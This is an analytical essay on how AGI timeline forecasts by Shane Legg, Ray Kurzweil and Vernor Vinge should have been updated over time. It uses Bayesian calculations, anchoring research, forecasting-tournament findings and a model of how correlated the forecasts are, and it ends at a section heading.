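By December 2025, when Legg talked to Hannah Fry, almost 16 years had passed, and the curve had given AGI a 43.2% chance of arriving in that time. It gave a 62.9% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, so 19.7 points of the remaining 56.8% fell between those dates. Given that AGI had not arrived, the updated chance of it arriving by the end of 2028 is 19.7/56.8, or about 35%.

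| Date, with no AGI so far | Chance by the end of 2028 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | 63% | December 2026 |
| January 2018 | 62% | Early 2027 |
| January 2020 | 60% | Mid-2027 |
| October 2023 | 49% | Early 2029 |
| December 2025 | 35% | Autumn 2030 |
| September 2026 | 28% | Spring 2031 |
| January 2027 | 25% | Mid-2031 |

Legg had given AGI less than a 2% chance of arriving before 2018, so its absence over the first eight years gave him little reason to update, and he was right to leave his date alone. The wait began to matter in the 2020s. Between October 2023 and January 2027, the updated median moves more than two years later.

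Legg gave 2028 as his mean in 2009 but as his median by October 2023, so the same date stood for a different forecast. If he was counting the whole of 2028, the 2023 median was about two years later than the one implied by his 2009 forecast, almost exactly the delay that the years without AGI should have caused on their own. If he had still been quoting a mean in October 2023, it should have been in the second half of 2030.

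On Legg's curve, the chance that AGI arrives within the next twelve months, given none so far, rises from 4.5% in January 2020 to 13% in January 2027. Open Philanthropy has published a method in which this chance falls as the wait goes on. The forecaster chooses the chance that the first attempt at AGI succeeds, and each failure lowers the chance for the next attempt. The forecaster also chooses when to start counting, what counts as one attempt, and a number of imaginary past successes that controls how quickly failures reduce the estimate.

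The simplest version is Laplace's rule, under which something that has failed n times has a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding next time. If we count one attempt a year since 1956, when the field of AI got its name, the chance of success in the next year falls from 1.8% in January 2010 to 1.4% in January 2027. Laplace's rule suits a problem of unknown difficulty that people attack in much the same way every year. Legg expected AGI once there was enough computing power and data, so he thought later attempts were much more likely to succeed than early ones. Someone who doubts that argument should also doubt the shape of his curve, and should think the wait counted against his forecast even more than the table shows.

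### How much good news Legg needed

A probability of 35% is odds of 35 to 65, and a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. To raise Legg's probability from 35% to 50%, everything he had learned about AI since 2009, apart from the fact that AGI had not arrived, had to have a combined likelihood ratio of 65/35, or about 1.9.

Suppose a coin is either ordinary or has heads on both sides. Each time it lands heads, the odds that it has two heads double. In December 2025 Legg needed evidence about as strong as one such result.

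The answer depends on whether his "by 2028" includes the year 2028, so the table gives both readings. His November 2026 figure was explicitly for arrival before 2028.

| When he spoke | His forecast | Chance by the end of 2028 from waiting alone | Likelihood ratio needed | Chance before 2028 from waiting alone | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 50% | 49% | 1.06 | 40% | 1.5 |
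| December 2025 | 50% | 35% | 1.9 | 24% | 3.1 |
| September 2026 | 50% | 28% | 2.6 | 16% | 5.1 |
| November 2026 | 65% | – | – | 14% | 11 |

If Legg was counting the whole of 2028, he needed almost no encouraging evidence to justify his October 2023 forecast, yet he spoke as if he had a great deal. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he told Patel that language models had changed "something fundamental" because researchers now had a scalable way to build systems with some degree of understanding. The models still lacked episodic memory, the ability to learn a specific fact quickly and recall it the next day, but he saw relatively clear ways to fix this and most of their other faults.

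Two explanations could reconcile these statements. Legg had predicted in 2009 that powerful sequence models would arrive within about ten years, so their arrival may have impressed him without surprising him. Or he may not have been comparing his forecast with the 2009 one. A forecaster who had updated on both the years without AGI and major good news would probably have given a median earlier than the end of 2028.

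A likelihood ratio of 1.9 in December 2025 is easy to defend. In the two years since the interview with Patel, companies had trained models to reason at length before answering, which was one of the things Legg had said was missing. He had expected this soon, but he can't have been certain of it, and it's easy to believe such progress would be nearly twice as likely if AGI was about three years away.

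The ratio of 11 needed for his November 2026 forecast is equivalent to between three and four tosses of the coin. Only part of that evidence had to arrive that autumn, because Legg had kept repeating 50% while the years without AGI lowered the probability his old forecast implied. If "by 2028" had always meant before 2028, his September forecast already implied a ratio of about 5, and the news of the next ten weeks had to supply a ratio of only a little over 2. If it had meant by the end of 2028, the news had to supply a ratio of about 5.

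Inc. Russia reports the revision alongside several scientific results from that month, and warns that independent researchers had not yet checked many of them. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, these results include a new way to describe the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, on a grid of points in space and time. Physicists had been trying to do this for more than fifty years. Nathaniel Craig proposed the method with the help of GPT-6 Astra, and says it needs more work before anyone can use it.

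A likelihood ratio of 5 would mean, for example, that Legg had given results like these a 50% chance of appearing by November 2026 if AGI was coming before 2028, and a 10% chance otherwise. That difference seems too large for minimal AGI. A system can prove theorems and still fail at everyday tasks, so progress in mathematics would be likely even if those failures lasted into the 2030s. A ratio of 2 is much more plausible. The evidence that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate is more relevant to the date, because faster research should help with the everyday failures too.

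### The wider forecast of 2011

A log-normal curve starting in January 2011 fits Legg's 2011 interview answers (10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050) to within a percentage point. Its median is 17 years and its spread σ is 0.67, nearly twice that of the 2009 curve.

He would have had to move this forecast much further. With no AGI by January 2027, the median moves from the start of 2028 to the autumn of 2036, a delay of nearly nine years, compared with four and a half for the 2009 forecast. In the discussion about whether AI would ever arrive, the vaguer forecaster lost less confidence after a long wait. Here the question is when AGI will arrive, and the vaguer forecast is delayed longer because much of its remaining probability lies in the 2030s and 2040s.

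Repeating 2028 therefore also required stronger evidence. The wait alone would have reduced Legg's probability of AGI by the end of 2028 to 30% in October 2023 and 19% in December 2025. To say 50% on those dates, he needed evidence with likelihood ratios of 2.4 and 4.2. In November 2026, he needed a ratio of about 23 to say that AGI had a 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The 2011 figures may be a better guide to what Legg believed in 2023, because he used 2028 as a median in both interviews. A ratio of 2.4 also fits his enthusiasm about language models better than 1.06 does. But he restated the 2009 mode and mean at the end of 2011, after giving the interviewer the wider range, and IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* traces his 2023 forecast to that restatement. The record doesn't show which set of numbers he was updating, if either.

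When AGI arrives, anyone will be able to compare the two forecasts by the probability each gave to the year in which it happens.

| AGI arrives in | Probability from the 2009 curve | Probability from the 2011 curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| 2028 | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| 2035 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 2040 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 2050 | 0.12% | 0.68% |

If AGI arrives in 2028, the 2009 forecast will have given that year 1.8 times as much probability as the 2011 forecast and will lead by about 0.6 on the logarithmic score. If AGI arrives in 2050, the 2011 forecast will have given that year 5.5 times as much and will lead by 1.7. The 2009 forecast does better for any year from 2027 to 2035, and the two are about level in 2036. Legg therefore took a risk in 2009, because his forecast would gain modestly if he was right and lose heavily if AGI came very late.

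The years without AGI give little reason to prefer one forecast over the other. The 2009 curve gave a 50% chance that AGI would not have arrived by January 2027, and the 2011 curve gave 54%.

### How much the reconstruction can bear

The curves are reconstructions from a few published numbers. A log-normal curve needs a starting date, and Legg didn't give one. January 2010 is the natural choice, because he published the post on 7 December 2009, according to a copy of *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that a reader forwarded to a mailing list that night. A curve starting then also comes close to his published 90% region of 2018 to 2036. A curve with the same mode and mean that began in 2000 would have a wider region, from mid-2015 to 2040.

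David McFadzean drew a chart of the forecast, which Legg linked to in the post. After the link broke, a reader, Tim Tyler, put a copy on his own website. Aigazine's *agi probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline* describes the chart as showing a probability near zero in the early 2010s that rises steeply after 2020 and passes 50% by the late 2020s. The fitted curve does the same, although the description is too loose to confirm the month. Readers at the time took the chart to mean a 95% chance by 2045, while the fitted curve reaches 95% in 2040. If they were right, Legg's actual curve had a longer tail, and he probably needed somewhat stronger evidence than the calculations suggest.

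News reports give different deadlines for Legg's forecast. Losey (2023), in *Shane Legg’s Vision*, took the forecast in the interview with Patel to cover the next five years, until October 2028. IT之家 reported it both as 50% by 2028 and as 50% before the end of the decade. If Legg meant the end of 2029, the wait alone would have left him at 56%, so his 50% would mean that the news since 2009 had been slightly disappointing. That reading seems unlikely, given how he talked about language models, but it shows how much moving the deadline by a year can change the conclusion.

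He may also have changed the event he was forecasting. If so, it was probably between 2009, when his phrase was "roughly human level", and his 2023 interview with Patel. The definition he gave Patel, a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, is nearly the same as the minimal AGI he described to Fry in 2025. In both interviews he also wanted people to search for failures and find none.

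If in 2009 Legg meant something like full AGI, which he now expects three to six years after minimal AGI, his forecast for minimal AGI would have been three to six years earlier. Even then, he would need favorable evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 to 1.5 to put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% in December 2025. The easier target was more likely to be reached by 2028, but it was also more likely to have been reached already, so its absence counted more heavily against the forecast.

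The calculation also assumes that AGI will come one day. Legg excluded catastrophes such as a nuclear war, but he might have kept a small probability that AGI is impossible or that people never build it. If that probability was 10%, it should have grown to 18% by January 2027, and the median for the 2009 curve would be late 2032 instead of mid-2031.

### Vinge's range

Vinge gave no probabilities for his range of 2005 to 2030, so doing the same calculation for him requires guessing what he meant by "surprised" and how likely he thought each year in the range was.

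Suppose he meant a 5% chance of arrival before 2005 and a 5% chance after 2030, with the other 90% spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. By January 2010 five of those years had passed, which should have raised his chance of an arrival after 2030 from 5% to about 6%. He could repeat his forecast that year without any good news, since an outcome with a 6% chance would still be a surprise. If "surprised" meant 15% on each side, the chance should have risen to 21%, and he would have needed a little good news to repeat the forecast.

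The wait matters much more by January 2027, when only four years of the range remain. If superhuman intelligence hasn't arrived by then, the 5% version leaves a 73% chance that it comes by the end of 2030, and the 15% version leaves 42%. With a log-normal curve from 1993 instead of an even spread, the figures are 46% and 25%, because that curve peaks early in the range and puts very little probability on the last years. Vinge's sentence is therefore compatible with any chance from 25% to 73%, before counting any of the progress in AI since he wrote it.

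## Anchoring, and how to tell it from justified steadiness

Anyone who has said 2028 for years will probably start from 2028 the next time someone asks. People who start from a number tend to stay too close to it, an error that psychologists call anchoring. The best-known demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974).

In an experiment reported in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers to produce a number between 0 and 100. Each volunteer said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group given 10 and 45% in the group given 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the anchoring effect.

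The two groups started 55 points apart and finished 20 points apart, so about 36% of the gap remained. The medians would be the same if everyone had favoured an answer of about 34% but moved only 64% of the way there from the wheel's number.

A pull of that strength would delay a change of date but not prevent it. Suppose a forecaster has always said 2028, and a newcomer would say 2040 from the same evidence. The forecaster would say about 2036 this year. If she started from 2036 next year, she would say 2038, and the year after that she would be within a year of 2040. Anchoring this strong can't keep a date unchanged for seventeen years unless a fresh estimate would be close to it anyway. But a number that someone has worked out herself and defended in public may have a much stronger pull than a number from a wheel.

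Anchoring also makes ranges too narrow, because people tend to start from their best guess and not move far enough from it. Tversky and Kahneman reviewed studies in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time. In most of the studies, the true value fell outside the range about 30% of the time. In 2009, Carl Shulman had a similar worry about Legg's 90% region.

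Later experiments have mostly confirmed the effect. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated thirteen psychology findings with 36 groups of people, more than 6,000 in all. It tested anchoring with four questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, and found larger effects than the original study had. Anchoring is less reliable when people set prices. The economists Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated an experiment in which an arbitrary price influenced how much money people demanded to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a much weaker effect.

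Unlike a number on a wheel, a forecaster's old date contains information, so staying fairly close to it isn't always a mistake. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich studied anchors that people supply for themselves. Americans asked when George Washington became president often start from 1776, which they know is too early, and work forwards. Paying people for accuracy did make them adjust further from anchors like this, so a forecaster who tries hard can probably move away from her old date.

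### Other reasons a forecast stays put

People also tend to draw too little from evidence even when no arbitrary number is involved. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards called this conservatism. Suppose an urn holds red and white balls, two-thirds of one colour and the rest of the other, and you want to know whether red is more common. Each red ball you draw doubles the odds that it is, and each white ball halves them. Four reds and one white make the odds 8 to 1, while twelve reds and eight whites make them 16 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman report that most people find the smaller sample more convincing, and that the odds people give are generally far too cautious.

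A conservative forecaster changes her forecast in the right direction but by too little, so her record should show a series of small changes. Someone attached to a public commitment may not change the forecast at all, because changing it would be embarrassing or expensive. A $20,000 bet and the argument of several books depended on Kurzweil's 2029 date. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes two excuses that forecasters often use when their predictions fail, that the event nearly happened or that it will happen eventually. Neither Kurzweil nor Legg has needed an excuse yet, because their deadlines haven't passed.

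The remaining possibility is that the forecaster keeps checking and the evidence keeps supporting the date. To justify Legg's steadiness, the evidence up to the end of 2025 needed to favor his date only modestly, with a likelihood ratio of about 2 if his "by 2028" included 2028 itself.

### What forecasting tournaments found

The best evidence about how good forecasters change their minds comes from a tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events and could revise them at any time. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed 515 forecasters from the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and 481 questions, half of which closed within 81 days.

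They measured how often people revised their forecasts, how large the revisions were, and how often people deliberately re-entered the same number. To avoid circular results, they measured these habits on half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on squared errors and runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.5.

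The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, changed a forecast by 20 percentage points at a time, and re-entered an old number in 19% of forecasts. The table shows the scores that the statistical model predicts when one habit changes and the others stay average.

| Habit | Less than average | Predicted score | More than average | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
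| Size of each revision | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that repeat the last one | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

The best forecasters revised often and by small amounts. *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, published in 2015, also lists frequent updating among the main predictors of accuracy in the tournament. Forecasters who repeated an old number scored slightly worse, but that link became too weak to distinguish from chance once Atanasov and colleagues controlled for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

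People who made small revisions were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct. The small revisions didn't cause their accuracy. When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, scores got up to 4% worse. Frequent revisers started no more accurate than anyone else but improved as a question went on. A date that hardly moves could therefore reflect a good first estimate. That is the most favourable reading of Legg's record that this evidence allows, but it doesn't justify never reconsidering a forecast.

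Atanasov and colleagues suggest that these habits could help identify good forecasters on questions that are slow to resolve, such as the emergence of disruptive technologies. They didn't test this, and there are reasons to doubt it. Legg's forecast had stood for about 75 times as long as the median tournament question when he raised it. Tournament forecasters could learn from their scores over an average of 113 questions, whereas nobody has received a score for predicting AGI. News on a three-month question usually bears directly on the answer, but a new result in AI research often doesn't bear clearly on a date twenty years away.

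The researchers warn that the pattern may not hold where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, which release a few very informative results. AI forecasting may be similar. Little evidence about Legg's date appeared between 2010 and 2012, but a great deal appeared in November 2026.

### Signs that separate the two

A sign is useful only if a forecaster who weighs the evidence would show it more often than one who repeats an old number. Five signs meet this standard:

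1. **She says in advance what would change her mind.** An estimate based on reasons depends on things that could turn out differently, so she should be able to name some of them.
2. **Her range changes even when her central date doesn't.** Good and bad news can cancel out in the middle of a distribution, but they will rarely leave all of it the same.
3. **The event keeps its definition.** Otherwise she can keep the year by changing what is supposed to happen in it.
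4. **When one reason fails, another that she had already given still supports the date.** A reason that she finds afterwards counts for less, since it is easy to find reasons for a number one already believes.
5. **She moves when strong evidence arrives.** The move should also be large enough, which is much harder for an outsider to judge.

None of these signs is proof, because a stubborn forecaster can publish a list of conditions and ignore it, and a careful one may never explain her reasoning.

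### Legg

Legg named one milestone in advance, the game-learning machine he described in 2011, but he didn't say what would move his date later. The proto-AGI he had predicted had not appeared by the end of 2019, which was the obvious time to reconsider the date, but the record doesn't show whether that miss changed his forecast.

Legg's range doubled between the 2009 blog post and the 2011 interview, while his date stayed at 2028. People usually give ranges that are too narrow, so this looks like a sensible correction. But at the end of 2011 he went back to the narrower curve, which shared little with the interview's range except 2028. This is probably the best evidence of anchoring in his record. It suggests he remembered the centre and worked out the rest again each time.

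Legg's definition is harder to assess. By December 2025, when The Decoder reported on it, his forecast was for "minimal AGI", which may be a lower bar than the one he had in mind in 2009. But when others declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, he held to a stricter standard, though he could have agreed and claimed to have been right early. That is some evidence that he hadn't lowered the bar to protect his date, although being strict didn't yet make his forecast wrong, since it had more than a year left.

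His reasons have held up fairly well. The methods he named in 2009 fell out of favour, but his argument from computing power didn't depend on them, and he had put it on record before they failed. His argument from data counts for less because he didn't set it out clearly until 2023.

Legg said 50% in October 2023, March 2024, December 2025 and September 2026, and then 65%. Three of his last five statements therefore repeated the one before, a rate of 60%, compared with 19% for the average tournament forecaster. This comparison is a little unfair to him, because interviewers kept asking the question and he answered in round numbers, so someone with an estimate of 53% would also have said 50%.

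The wording of the question may also have kept him at 50%, the most familiar probability. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for values they were 90% sure of, in effect giving odds of 9 to 1, and asked another group for the odds on those same values. The second group's median odds were only 3 to 1. People asked for the probability of a given value seem to start from even odds and adjust too little.

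The November 2026 revision shows that Legg was not simply repeating himself by then. It doesn't show whether he moved far enough, because a conservative forecaster would also have moved in the right direction. He also changed only the probability of the deadline he had always used, though he could have moved the date itself, for example to the second half of 2027.

### Kurzweil

Kurzweil treats the steadiness of his forecast as a point in his favour. At SXSW in 2017 he noted how consistent his date had been, and in interviews he often tells a story, which varies from one telling to the next, about a Stanford meeting where everyone else thought he was wrong.

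Kurzweil told it in June 2024 in Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, when asked whether things had gone as he expected. He also told it to BBC Science Focus, in *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, and in the March 2025 talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*.

| Where he told it | Who attended | How many thought AGI would come | When they expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
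| Science Friday | About 1,000 people from around the world | Everybody | 100 years on average, several hundred for some, nobody within 30 |
| BBC Science Focus | 1,000 people | The conference as a whole | 100 years, and not within 30 |
| Barcelona talk | Several hundred AI experts | About 80% | 100 years |

He probably means the symposium "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised at Stanford in April 2000. If so, the date in the title was a hundred years away, which may have influenced the audience's estimate.

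The differences between the accounts don't matter much. Kurzweil was speaking from memory about 25 years later, and the outline is plausible, since experts in the 2000s did tend to give dates late in the century. In every version, he is the lone forecaster whom events are proving right. On Science Friday he added that nobody at the meeting had expected it within 30 years "but now everybody is saying that". He was exaggerating, since the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047. Someone who tells the story this way can't change the date without giving up the story's point.

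In the same interview, Kurzweil said he saw no reason to change his 2029 prediction for the Turing test, but that it "probably will happen sooner than that." This implies that his median is earlier than 2029, which makes it hard to treat 2029 as his estimate. He may be treating it as the latest likely date, much as Vinge treated 2030. If so, he has published no central estimate, and nobody can tell whether news about AI has changed his mind.

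Kurzweil has given no range since 1999, and his earlier one, 2020 to 2070, was extremely wide. His bet with Kapor defines how he would lose in 2029, but there is no record of what would have made him change the date before then. He has also made the event he predicts for 2029 more demanding, which amounts to becoming more optimistic without moving the date.

Kurzweil's reasons have shifted too. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing in 2023, which left six years for the software. On Science Friday he said he had figured that people needed about a trillion calculations a second, and that computing would reach this level in 2029. He probably meant a trillion per dollar, because he had just given the current figure per dollar as 135 billion. In that case $1,000 would buy 10^15 calculations a second in 2029. That is a twentieth of his 2001 estimate for the brain, reached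 six years later, with no time left for software. Both the target and the schedule had changed, and the answer was still 2029. He may have simplified for radio, but he seems to have kept the year fixed and fitted the calculation to it.

In his defence, Kurzweil kept his date even when it made him look foolish. Someone who cared mainly about his audience would have moved it to 2050 in the 2000s, when experts thought he was decades too early. He seems to have kept it because he really believed the computing trend would continue. But the trend turned out slower than he had forecast, so he should have moved his date later.

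### Vinge

Vinge's case needs much less explanation. He gave a wide range, and the last known repetition of it was in 2010, before most of the evidence arrived.

Vinge was better than Kurzweil at saying what could prove him wrong, both in his 1993 remarks on how much computing a neuron might do and in his 2007 talk. He published no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether his view of the years inside the range changed. He said only that a date outside it would leave him "surprised", which is almost as vague as "might happen", a phrase that *Forecasting tournaments* says can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. His four routes to superhuman intelligence gave him several independent reasons for the range, so he would not have had to move it if one route failed.

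Vinge lived to see ChatGPT, but there is no record of whether it changed his forecast range, so we don't know whether strong evidence would have moved him.

### Forecasters who revised often

If frequent revision brings people closer to the truth, forecasters who revise often should end up closer to one another, and in some cases they have. In 2020 the median on Metaculus put AGI about fifty years away, or around 2070, according to 80,000 Hours. By February 2026 the median was 2033. Demis Hassabis ended up close to Legg's date in less than a year, although Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that news outlets disagree about the figures he gave along the way.

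Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his forecast later and then earlier. In April 2025 he and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding by 2027. By the end of that year they thought the early 2030s more likely, and Kokotajlo said things seemed to be going somewhat slower than the scenario (HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, 2026). Their new model gave central dates of May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, attributes the delay partly to limits on electricity, data centres and chips. By November 2026 the group had reversed much of that delay. Legg gave 50% throughout, then 65%.

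Other forecasters haven't converged. In 2022 the AI researchers' median was 2060, about ten years earlier than the Metaculus median had been in 2020. The researchers' median moved to 2047 a year later, but by 2026 the Metaculus median was 2033, fourteen years earlier. The order has reversed and the gap hasn't narrowed, although the two groups' definitions differ and nobody has the researchers' answers for 2026.

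Forecasters can also converge because they listen to one another. A reader's comment on the Astral Codex Ten post *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* raises this possibility about Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential forecast based on the brain's computing power. Cotra later revised it in the direction that opinion around her was moving. She described most of the changes as "updates made from thinking about things more and talking about them with people", and said that events in the world had played a smaller part. Thinking harder is a good reason to revise a forecast, but someone whose estimate follows the people around her can make frequent, small changes like those of the best tournament forecasters without learning anything new about when AGI will come. Hassabis has a further reason to speak of short timelines. According to Tom's Guide, he acknowledged using some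 of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take AGI more seriously.

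## How many independent forecasts the three dates amount to

The dates that Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg named are within two years of one another. Their agreement would be a strong reason to take the dates seriously if they had reached them separately and from different evidence. If one person supplied the argument and the others adopted it, the three dates together are little more evidence than a single forecast.

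### From Good to Vinge

In 1965, I. J. Good published his argument about machines that design better machines. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge quoted both statements in his 1993 paper. With only seven years of the century left, he kept the argument but gave a later range of dates, starting in 2005.

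Few later writers seem to have repeated Good's date. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, says he had only ever seen Good's paper cited for the one paragraph that describes the "intelligence explosion". The date comes from a different passage.

Vinge relied on the trend in computer hardware for his date, and he cited Hans Moravec's estimate of when computers would match the brain. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) had forecast human equivalence in machines within forty years. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 covers most of the period in which Moravec expected the hardware to match the brain, and Moravec's estimate probably shaped that range.

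Vinge didn't simply adopt Moravec's schedule, though. He expected that writing the software would take many false starts, so machines would become self-aware only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. That would be well after 2030 on Moravec's slowest schedule. But he also thought that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building a mind from nothing, and could happen sooner.

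Vinge's references do not include Kurzweil's 1990 book, which gave a range of 2020 to 2070 for the Turing test. They do include a private communication from Charles Platt, whose complaint had prompted Vinge to name specific years. Two years later Platt interviewed Moravec for *Wired*, according to a prediction database at Elon University. Few people were discussing these questions in the early 1990s, and several of them knew one another.

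### What Moravec's forty years meant

Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) contains the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which gives 2028, the year Legg later gave. Some commentators think Moravec was forecasting intelligent machines. Others checked the book and found only a forecast that a personal computer would match the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky's 2021 essay on biological estimates includes an imaginary Moravec who projects strong AI for about 2010.

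The hardware reading fits the book's chart best. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) describes the chart's two lines. One marked the brain's capacity, which Moravec put at 10 trillion operations a second. The other rose exponentially and showed machine capacity, based on how much computing a dollar had bought at different times. The lines crossed four decades later. In the book's text, Moravec calculated that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030.

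These figures are consistent with each other. Moravec wrote in *The Universal Robot*, a paper from the early 1990s, that machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a ten-thousandfold fall in price, from $10 million to $1,000, takes about 27 years. So if a personal computer matches the brain in 2030, a supercomputer should match it in about 2003.

Moravec gave a later date for minds. In the book's opening sentence, quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he predicted that robots with human intelligence would be "common within fifty years", or by 2038. The blurb for *Mind Children* reproduced on LibraryThing probably helped to confuse the two dates, because it described machines matching humans within forty years in their capacity to reason and in other respects.

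Moravec himself did little to separate the date when computers would be fast enough from the date when human-level AI would arrive. In 2004 he described how his expectations for "human level robotic intelligence" had changed, and nearly every date he listed was the year when some computer would be fast enough. In July 2026 Infobae reported that when *New York* magazine asked him in an interview whether the 1988 prediction still held, he answered that things were more or less on course.

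His forecasts for minds, as opposed to hardware, moved later through the 1990s.

| Written | What Moravec expected of robots | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | By 2038 |
| Early 1990s | Robots that reason, with most human abilities | 2030–2040 |
| 1995 | No job that people do better than robots | 2040 |
| 1999 | Robot brains start to rival human intelligence | By 2050 |

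The last of these comes from Moravec's magazine article *Rise of the Robots*. By then he expected cheap hardware to match the brain in the 2020s, so he was allowing two decades or more for the minds to follow, while Kurzweil allowed six years. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec explained why he thought the work would be slow. AI programs had imitated some rational thought, but he considered that about a millionth of the problem. He thought the rest was seeing, moving and common sense, which he expected robots to acquire in stages, roughly as animals had.

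The hardware argument alone therefore doesn't lead to a date near 2030. Kurzweil and Legg also shared the assumption that the right software would soon follow cheap computing. The man who had done most to develop the hardware argument did not accept that assumption.

### What Kurzweil and Legg took from others

Kurzweil probably learned from Moravec. Moravec had plotted computing power per dollar, starting with a person doing sums by hand, more than a decade before Kurzweil published his chart of 49 machines. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, a Moravec essay on a website of Kurzweil's writings, describes the same acceleration as Kurzweil did, with computing power for a given price doubling every two years before the 1980s, every eighteen months during them and every year in the 1990s. But the essay mentions the computers of 1999 in the past tense, so it is too late to be a source for Kurzweil's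 1999 book. Kurzweil also collected his own data and used an estimate of the brain's computing power 200 times Moravec's.

Kurzweil named his 2005 book after the singularity, a term Vinge had popularized. But he had published his 2029 forecast in 1999, and no known text connects the 2029 date with Vinge.

Legg is the only one of the three who has said publicly where his reasoning came from. The two points he took from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the exponential growth of computing power and of data, are premises. But IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023) dates Legg's search for his "2028 goalpost" to 2001, when he read the book.

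Legg probably did not take his date from Kurzweil's book, because Kurzweil's year was 2029 and Legg's was 2025. The book also can't have been the source if Legg settled on 2025 in 1999 and read it in 2001. But if he misremembered and read it when it came out in 1999, it could have prompted his forecast.

Legg may have accepted one of the two premises much earlier. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he boasted that people were wrong to tell him in 1990 that supercomputers couldn't keep improving exponentially for another decade. He was apparently already arguing for the trend nine years before Kurzweil's book appeared.

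| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Good to Vinge, the idea | Vinge quotes him | Documented |
| Moravec to Vinge, the hardware estimate | Vinge cites *Mind Children* | Documented |
| Moravec to Vinge, the range 2005–2030 | The two ranges nearly coincide | Probable |
| Moravec to Kurzweil, the method | Similar charts, and an essay on Kurzweil's site | Probable |
| Vinge to Kurzweil, the year 2029 | A shared word, which Kurzweil used for a different date | Merely possible |
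| Kurzweil to Legg, the premises | Legg says so | Documented |
| Kurzweil to Legg, the date | The years differ and the order of events is unclear | Merely possible |

### What three correlated forecasts are worth

Averaging several forecasts helps because some people guess too early and others too late, so their errors partly cancel. The average is then closer to the truth than most of the guesses. Errors that the forecasters share don't cancel, however many forecasts are averaged.

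Let n be the number of forecasts and r the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Suppose each forecast has an error with variance σ². The average of the n forecasts then has a variance of

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The average of m independent forecasts has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasts:

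m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three forecasts with r = 0.8 are worth 3/2.6, or about 1.15 independent ones.

A correlation that high can easily arise. Suppose the forecasters' shared assumptions put them all off by the same amount, typically 12 years, and each person's own judgement adds a further error of about 6 years. The shared variance is 144 and the total variance is 180, so r is 144/180 = 0.8. One forecaster has a typical error of 13.4 years, and the average of three has a typical error of 12.5 years. If the three had been independent, the typical error of their average would have been 7.7 years.

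| Average correlation, r | Effective number of 3 forecasts | Of 60 forecasts | Of any number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 60 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nobody can measure r for Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg, because AGI arrives only once. Their texts suggest that r is high for Kurzweil and Legg, who both relied on the hardware trend and believed that software would soon follow. Vinge's errors should be less correlated with theirs, since one of his four routes was biological and didn't need better computers. If r is 0.8 for Kurzweil and Legg and 0.5 for Vinge with each of them, the average is 0.6 and the three forecasts are worth about 1.4 independent ones. These correlations are guesses, but the average would have to be 0.25 or lower for the three to be worth at least two.

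### Copying an answer and working from the same data

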